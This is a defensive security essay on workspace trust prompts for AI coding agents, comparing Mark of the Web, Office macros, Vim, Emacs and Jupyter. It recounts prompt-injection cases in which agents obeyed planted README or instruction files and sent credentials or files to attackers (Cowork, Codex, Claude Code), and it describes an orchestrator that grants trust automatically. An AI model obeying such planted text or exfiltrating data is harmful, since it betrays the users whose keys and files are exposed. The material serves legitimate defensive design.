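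Office opens a file in Protected View if Windows has recorded that it came from the internet. The record, called the Mark of the Web, is hidden data attached to the file. It contains a number for the type of source and, since Windows 10, often the web address. Browsers write it when they download a file, and Outlook writes it when someone saves an attachment (Stevens, 2025, *Mark of the Web*).

Every program that later handles the file must preserve the mark. The table draws on text/plain (2016), a blog post by Eric Lawrence that he updated until 2024, and on Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

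| How the file reaches the user | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|
| Download in a common browser | The browser normally writes it |
| ZIP archive unpacked with Windows Explorer | Explorer copies the archive's mark to every file |
| Archive unpacked with 7-Zip 22.0 | 7-Zip copies the mark only if the user has chosen that option |
| Copy on a USB stick formatted as FAT32 | The stick can't store the mark, so it disappears |
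| Folder kept up to date by OneDrive | OneDrive's sync program doesn't write a mark |
| Download with the command-line tool curl | curl doesn't write a mark |

Files can also lose the mark's protection in less obvious ways. Byeon (2026) notes that 7-Zip and another archive program needed patches in early 2025 to keep the mark on files extracted from nested archives. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) warns that if a program saves a file before marking it, another program may open the file in between.

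Developer tools have used the mark too. Hanselman (2010) showed Visual Studio warning about a downloaded project file. If the developer downloads birdcount in a browser and unpacks it with Explorer, every file has the mark, including the Git configuration. Another archive program might leave the files unmarked, and Git doesn't add the mark when it clones a repository.

Windows can't distinguish a file without a mark from one the user created. An attacker therefore only needs to deliver a file by a route that drops the mark, and doesn't have to forge anything.

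### Macros, the pause and the attackers' response

Even with Protected View, people turned macros on by clicking a button in a yellow warning, and attackers wrote documents that urged them to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would remove the button for files marked as coming from the internet and block their macros. To run them, users have to remove the mark in the file's properties.

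Office makes several checks before it blocks macros. It lets them run if the file is in a folder the user or employer has designated as trusted, if a trusted publisher has signed them, or if an organisation's policy allows them. It also lets them run in any document where the user had enabled them before the change.

Microsoft began testing the block on internet macros in Office in April 2022 and extended it to the main release channel in June. It withdrew the change in early July without announcing it. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* quotes a commenter who feared that small and mid-sized firms couldn't cope with the change. akountourides (2022), in *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*, worried about the effect on a software business and its clients. Another developer, who had just paid for a certificate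 to sign macros, complained about the withdrawal.

Security researchers also objected to the withdrawal, and Microsoft resumed the rollout on 27 July. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Resumes Rollout of Macro Blocking Feature*, the improvements Microsoft described were clearer instructions for users and administrators. Some businesses had evidently needed help keeping their legitimate macros working, and Microsoft could have published those instructions before the first attempt.

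Attackers had started to change their methods earlier. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using container files (such as disk images and archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Attackers favoured containers partly because the mark on the outer file often didn't reach the document inside. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC Ireland, 2022) reported a similar shift that June and attributed it to Microsoft's changes.

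These figures are weaker evidence than the AutoRun ones. Proofpoint's data end before the July rollout, so attackers were responding mostly to announcements and to an earlier restriction on an older type of Excel macro. Proofpoint also acknowledges that a few large criminal groups can change the totals a lot. Most importantly, Proofpoint counted attackers' campaigns, whereas Microsoft's tool had counted infected computers, so we can't tell from Proofpoint's figures whether the attackers' new methods worked as well as the old ones.

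Attackers kept changing methods afterwards, seemingly because each new restriction blocked the one they were using. According to IBM, criminals used disk images in 2022 and then attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in the first three months of 2023. IBM saw very few of these attachments after March and credits Microsoft's decision to block dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents.

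In October 2025 Microsoft turned off side-pane previews in Windows for marked files (Microsoft, 2025). A preview only displays a file, but a hostile file could use a reference to an outside address to leak a form of the user's login credentials during the preview. text/plain's *Windows Shell Previews* (2025) reports that a bug made the change more annoying than intended, because Windows could still treat a file as marked after the user had removed the mark.

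### Text editors and notebooks

A text file can also contain settings for the editor that opens it. In Vim, a modeline is a line near the top or bottom of a file that sets options such as tab width. Vim applies modelines without asking, so for safety it allows them to set only options, not run general commands, and rejects options that name a program to run.

Some Vim options contain expressions that Vim evaluates, which makes them harder to make safe than simple settings such as tab width. In 2019, a flaw in Vim's restrictions on such expressions, CVE-2019-12735, allowed a file to run commands when someone opened it. Vim's developers fixed the flaw and also changed the default so that modelines, the lines in a file that set editor options, could no longer set options containing expressions. People who relied on this feature had to turn it back on, but modelines could still set tab widths.

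The text editor Emacs checks a file's settings by value as well as by name. A setting can have a test for safe values, such as requiring a line length to be a whole number. Emacs applies values that pass and asks the user about the rest. The user can accept a value once or save the approval in their own configuration. Emacs won't save approval for the riskiest settings, such as the list of folders it loads code from.

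These questions covered the settings in a file but missed another way to run code. Macros in Emacs's own programming language, unlike Office macros, are pieces of code that rewrite other code. Emacs sometimes had to expand a file's macros to suggest completions or check for errors, and a hostile macro could then run any code. According to the new manual text carried on the LibrePlanet mailing list (2024), opening such a file and editing it a little could be enough to trigger this. OSV's *CVE-2024-53920* (2024) lists the flaw in versions before 30.1. Claude Code's early check of Yarn's version had a similar flaw.

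Emacs 30.1, released in February 2025, added a setting called `trusted-content`, which lists the files and folders a person trusts. People can still read and edit a file outside the list, but Emacs switches off the features that might run code, and the error checker displays a warning. Because the list is empty by default, developers lose these features even in their own code until they add it. According to the release notes reproduced in Openwall (2025), editing modes must leave the decision to trust everything to the user.

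A Jupyter notebook contains code and the saved results of earlier runs. Opening it doesn't run the code, but the results can include web content with scripts that could run in the user's browser and make Jupyter execute code. Jupyter therefore shows plain text and images immediately, removes the dangerous parts of web content, and blocks scripts until the user trusts the notebook.

Jupyter also tries to recognise the user's own work so that it doesn't have to ask. When someone runs the cells and saves the notebook, Jupyter signs its contents with a secret key kept outside the notebook. The next time the notebook opens, a matching signature shows that the results are the ones this user trusted. If a colleague has changed the file, the signature no longer matches. The user can then trust the notebook explicitly or rerun the cells, which replaces the colleague's results. Rerunning them takes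 computing time, and the user should read the code first.

### What agents can borrow

A coding agent's equivalent of Protected View is a restricted mode in which the agent can still explain the folder, as in Bob and Gemini CLI. This mode can't be as isolated as Word's sandbox if the model runs on a provider's servers.

Agents could also use a record of where files came from, but they should never treat a missing record as a reason for trust. On Windows, a file that loses the mark showing it came from the internet also loses the protection that goes with it. Emacs and Jupyter treat a file as untrusted unless the user's own records show otherwise, so losing a record only inconveniences the user. An agent could treat the internet mark as a reason for extra caution, for example when someone unpacks an archive inside a trusted folder.

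Vim and Emacs also show that a program can apply a few settings from a stranger's file without asking, as long as it limits their values. If the tab width has to be a number, no value can do much harm. But limiting the values isn't enough for a powerful setting like Claude Code's permission mode, even though its values come from a short, fixed list. An agent's developers would have to consider what each value does as well as its type.

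No such check can show whether the prose in an instruction file is safe for a model to follow. Word doesn't have this problem because it displays text without acting on it. When a hostile document contains instructions to enable macros, only a person can comply, and Word keeps the macros off until they do. A coding agent passes the same kind of text to a model, which may comply on its own.

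## Which automatic behaviours can run before trust and which should wait

In most of the disclosed flaws in coding agents, a stranger wrote an ordinary file in the workspace, and the harness acted on it before the person had answered the trust prompt. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three such reports about Claude Code. Each fix delayed reading and running the project's configuration until the person had answered. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though local files feel safer.

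Vendors largely agree that a project's own programs should wait for trust in interactive use. By late 2026 Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Bob and VS Code all documented this rule, and Zed's *Worktree trust* describes the same one. Cursor leaves the protection off by default in its editor. Google's August 2026 page describes it as off by default in Gemini CLI too, though another Google page lists it as on. Vendors agree less about whether a model may read an untrusted folder. Bob and Gemini CLI allow it, but VS Code doesn't. In headless mode Gemini CLI stops in an untrusted folder if the protection is on, whereas Claude Code runs the folder's hooks.

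A rule against running code from a workspace before anyone has decided to trust it would cover most of the flaws. It would not cover the redirected API key (CVE-2026-21852) or the suppressed trust prompt (CVE-2026-33068), because neither involved code from the workspace.

### Four questions about an early behaviour

For anything a harness does before the person answers, its developers can ask whether the workspace can choose:

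- a program that runs
- a destination that receives data
- text that steers the model
- whether and how the person is asked

Some automatic behaviours run a program specified by the folder. Hooks, MCP servers and the set-up commands in Cursor's worktrees are clear examples. GitSpawn and the Yarn flaws also belong here, because the harness started Git or Yarn, which then ran something else named in the folder's configuration. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) lists seven widely used tools whose configuration files can contain a shell command, including npm, Composer and Bundler. Zed starts tools that the user installed for the whole machine, even in a restricted project. That is reasonable for a tool that takes no instructions from the folder, but users also install Git for the whole machine, and Git reads the folder's configuration, so what a tool reads matters more than who installed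 it.

The redirected API key is the clearest case of an unsafe **destination**, but checking the address isn't always enough, because the account receiving the data matters too. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which ran in a virtual machine that was allowed to reach Anthropic's own servers. A file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files through those servers to the attacker's account. This happened during a task, but a start-up request could go wrong in the same way if the project supplied the login.

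**Text can steer the model.** Day and colleagues changed what a model did next by planting README files in trusted folders, and Trail of Bits did the same with hostile tool descriptions. Commit messages can also steer a model, so *Authority Is Not a String* treats command output as untrusted, along with the repository's files.

It matters both whether the person is asked and what the prompt says. A project's permission mode removed Claude Code's trust prompt, and so did a worktree's pointer to a trusted path (CVE-2026-40068). *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes six assistants that wrote to a file in the user's home directory through a link that looked like a project file. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so people were asked about the wrong file.

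A behaviour can run before the trust decision if it doesn't let the workspace choose a program, choose a destination, supply text that steers the agent, or influence the question of whether to trust the workspace. If the workspace can do any of the first three, the harness should wait for the decision, strip the dangerous part or isolate the behaviour. If the workspace can influence the trust question itself, waiting doesn't help, so the harness has to ignore the workspace's choice.

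Behaviours that look minor alone can also be dangerous in combination. Lee and colleagues found 15 security issues in eight agents. By combining issues from different components, they ran arbitrary code in five of the agents and stole data from anywhere on the machine in four.

### Eleven behaviours

The verdicts in the table apply to an interactive start on a developer's own machine. Evidence is strong if the outcome occurred in an agent before the person answered, and the vendor later fixed it. It is moderate if the outcome occurred in other circumstances, such as a headless run or a trusted folder, and weak if it comes from other software or from reasoning.

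| Behaviour | Worst documented outcome | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing files | In Commey's prototype, a file's name became part of a sandbox rule and loosened the sandbox | Run, treating names as plain text | Weak |
| Displaying text | Vim ran commands from a file when someone opened it (2019) | Run, ignoring any settings in the file and loading nothing it refers to | Weak |
| Parsing settings for display | A parser bug could run code, but Claude Code's settings flaws didn't involve one | Run, in code that can only print the result | Weak |
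| Applying settings | A project could redirect the user's API key, start programs and remove the trust prompt | Wait | Strong |
| Loading environment files | Hostile variables could run code on a build machine (Gemini CLI) | Wait | Moderate |
| Querying Git | The folder's Git configuration started a program in seven agents | Wait; if nobody can answer, run only if stripped and isolated | Strong |
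| Resolving dependencies | Asking Yarn for its version ran the project's code | Wait, but read a plain-data manifest as text | Strong |
| Starting MCP servers | A test program opened on top of Claude Code's unanswered trust prompt | Wait | Strong |
| Running hooks | Claude Code ran a project's hook before the trust prompt | Wait | Strong |
| Loading instruction files | Codex, running unattended, obeyed a planted instruction before the user's request | Run only if isolated, with a model that can read the folder and do nothing else | Moderate |
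| Contacting the model provider | File names, commit messages and the API key left the machine before the answer | Wait for trust, or for a request that plainly needs the model | Strong |

Claude Code has to read a project's settings file to list the project's permissions in its trust prompt, but Anthropic's account of its fixes recommends delaying the parsing of settings, as well as their use, until the person trusts the project. Claude Code can follow this advice and still show the list if a small, separate reader produces it and the code that applies settings doesn't read the file until the person agrees.

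Stripping dangerous variables from an environment file is a poor substitute for waiting to load the file until the environment is trusted. Any program can treat some variable as an instruction to run code, so a list of dangerous names "will always be incomplete", as Datadog Security Labs put it.

Git has the same problem to a lesser degree. Commey's prototype overrides 14 Git settings each time it runs Git, but some helper programs can still start because the repository chooses the names of the settings that start them. A sandbox that refuses to start anything outside Git's own toolchain has to stop those programs. This is why the verdict for runs where nobody can answer requires both stripping and isolation. Some comparisons can avoid the helpers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (November 2026), the view of changes in a cloud session uses the contents Git has stored, so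 comparison programs configured in the repository don't affect it.

### A start in birdcount that follows the table

The developer has unpacked the archive and starts an agent in the birdcount folder.

1. The harness reads the developer's own settings and its record of trusted folders, both in the home directory. The record doesn't include birdcount.
2. It lists the files, without following links that lead out of the folder. It reads the project settings, the MCP server definition, the package manifest and the instruction file as text, and takes the branch name from a file in the Git directory. So far it has started no other program and opened no connection.
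3. It shows the trust prompt and waits.

The prompt tells the developer what a yes would start, in words the harness supplies:

- A hook will print the date at the start of every session.
- The project's tests will run without a question.
- A local program that looks up species will start immediately, and it can reach files outside this folder.
- The project needs two libraries. Nothing has downloaded them yet.
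- The folder has its own Git configuration, which can start programs.
- The instruction file asks for short functions and British bird names. Its full text is one keypress away.

The developer can look around in restricted mode before deciding, trust the folder, or quit. Pressing Enter selects the first option, so a hasty developer ends up in restricted mode.

4. In restricted mode the developer asks for a summary. The harness explains that this will send files from the folder to the model provider, and uses the address and login from the developer's own settings. The model can read files inside birdcount and has no other tools. The summary appears under the harness's list and can't change it.
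5. The developer trusts the folder. The harness saves that answer in the home directory with hashes of the hook and server definitions, and discards the conversation from restricted mode.
6. It applies the project settings, runs the hook, starts the species server and loads the instruction file. Then it runs Git in a sandbox, with the known dangerous settings overridden. It leaves the two libraries alone until a task needs them, and the package manager's own rules about install scripts apply then.

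Before the developer consents, the harness therefore does only a limited amount with each part of birdcount. It shows the settings file, the manifest and the server definition without acting on them, and reads one line from the Git directory. It may send the instruction file to a model, but only as a document the developer has asked about. A separate consent question for the species server, like the one Claude Code has for project-defined servers, would let the developer trust the code but decline the server.

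This folder is harmless, so waiting produces only a short delay and a list, but the harness cannot determine this in advance.

### Running everything early on a disposable machine

The main alternative to waiting is to start the agent on a machine with nothing worth stealing, let anything in the folder run, and delete the machine afterwards. Datadog Security Labs recommend this for unfamiliar repositories, and Anthropic sells something similar.

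Anthropic's *Cloud environments* (November 2026) describes a fresh virtual machine for each cloud session, with a clone of the repository and none of the user's personal settings. The user's GitHub login stays outside the machine, so a hostile hook in the session could not copy it. A proxy adds the login to requests after they leave the machine. Users can store other keys in the same way.

It could still use the access that the proxy provides. The proxy rejects some operations, such as deleting a branch, but GitHub's own rules determine which branches a session may change. In an ordinary session with one repository, that repository's start-up hooks run. Every command can read the environment's variables, where some people will put keys despite Anthropic's warning. By default, a new environment can also reach many addresses, including large code hosts and cloud storage services where an attacker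 can open an account. Even with network access switched off, the session can contact Anthropic's API, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

The attack on Cowork took that kind of route. Anthropic stopped it with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own login. Anthropic also reports that the standard isolation software in its products held, but the outgoing traffic filter it had built itself failed. It later moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with programs on the user's computer. That may suit servers the user installed, but a disposable machine for birdcount would have to keep the species server inside.

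The archive also has to get into the isolated machine. Claude Code can upload a folder that has no copy on GitHub, but this requires Git on the developer's own machine. It would be safer to unpack birdcount inside the disposable machine and start the agent there.

Sandboxes on the developer's machine are more convenient but contain an agent less well. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks that assumed an attacker already controlled the agent. Of these, 56 succeeded against a tool allowlist and a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. Commey's own design also confines the agent process, which must ask a separate program for every file, command and connection. Against this design, two attacks succeeded and 14 were held for a person to review. The size of the gap is uncertain because Commey wrote both the design and the attacks, and approximated the existing sandboxes instead of running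 the products. But it is fairly clear that the gap arose because the ordinary sandbox covered only commands, and the attacker could act through everything else.

In that study's replay of the GitSpawn attack, the ordinary sandbox stopped the attack because Git ran inside the sandbox. In the real products, the harness had started Git outside it. Vendors could therefore contain a Git query at start-up by running the harness's own commands in the sandboxes they already have.

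The ordinary sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that left a file, such as an editor task or an agent hook, for another program to run later. Deleting a virtual machine doesn't help against these attacks if the developer has already copied the folder back, so only changes that somebody has read should leave the disposable machine. The two attacks that got past Commey's design both disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address, which is a good reason to keep secrets off the machine.

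Build machines often don't meet that condition, even though they are temporary. *GitInject* (2026) notes that agents in automated builds hold a repository token and can run shell commands and post comments that others see.

Little evidence has been published so far on isolating whole coding agents. Jha and colleagues, who surveyed 142 studies, observe that researchers have tested isolation against prompt injection mainly on general tasks rather than on repositories, where instructions and data are mixed. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that OpenAI documents sandboxing and controlled internet access for Codex, but the detailed accounts of what failed in practice come mostly from Anthropic and concern its own products.

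An agent can safely use a disposable machine instead of waiting for trust if the machine holds no keys, can reach few network addresses and returns only text that someone reviews. On a laptop full of logins and other people's projects, waiting is much easier to get right than isolation. Isolation also doesn't make a summary more accurate, since a README can mislead a model on any machine.

### Three objections

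People who automate agents are the first to notice the problems that waiting for trust causes. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026) describes a program that launches Claude Code sessions automatically. Text it sends while a trust dialog is open is lost, so it marks the folder as trusted before each launch to keep the dialog from appearing. That is understandable for someone's own projects, but the program makes the same decision for every folder anyone points it at. Vendors could offer a supported way to start a session with settings the operator has chosen, so that tools like this don't have to grant trust on a person's behalf.

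Waiting for trust is a small inconvenience for people at a keyboard. They are asked only once per folder, and in restricted mode they can already read the files and ask about them. Once they say yes, every feature is available. Strict isolation can be more disruptive because it lasts the whole session. Commey's design completed only four of seven realistic workflows, and the failures included setting up a Python virtual environment, an everyday task.

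The second objection is that people will say yes to the trust prompt anyway. Many will, judging by how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and for them waiting only postpones the harm. Some attacks don't come from the folder at all. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic found that an employee could be persuaded to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Limits on file access and network connections help against this kind of attack, but a trust prompt doesn't.

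This argument supports adding isolation, but it doesn't justify running things before the user decides whether to trust the folder. Running them early takes the choice away from careful people without protecting anyone else. Isolation and the trust prompt also support each other. Anthropic reports that the sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, and people who see fewer prompts may pay more attention to the one about trusting the folder.

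No list of dangerous behaviours stays complete. Commey concedes this about the prototype's list of files that other tools might run, and found eight flaws in the design while building its tests. The table is instead meant to list the few behaviours that may run before trust, so any behaviour that nobody has considered has to wait.

Permitted behaviours can change. If a file list starts to flag modified files, for example, the harness is calling Git again. The automated test for early Git calls can cover this too, if the test folder has a harmless command that leaves a marker in every place a program could start, and the test fails when a marker appears. Commey judged attacks in a similar way, by checking files and server logs instead of relying on the software's own report. The markers cover only the places someone thought of, so the test should also record every process and connection during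 the pre-trust period. In birdcount, that record should show only the harness.
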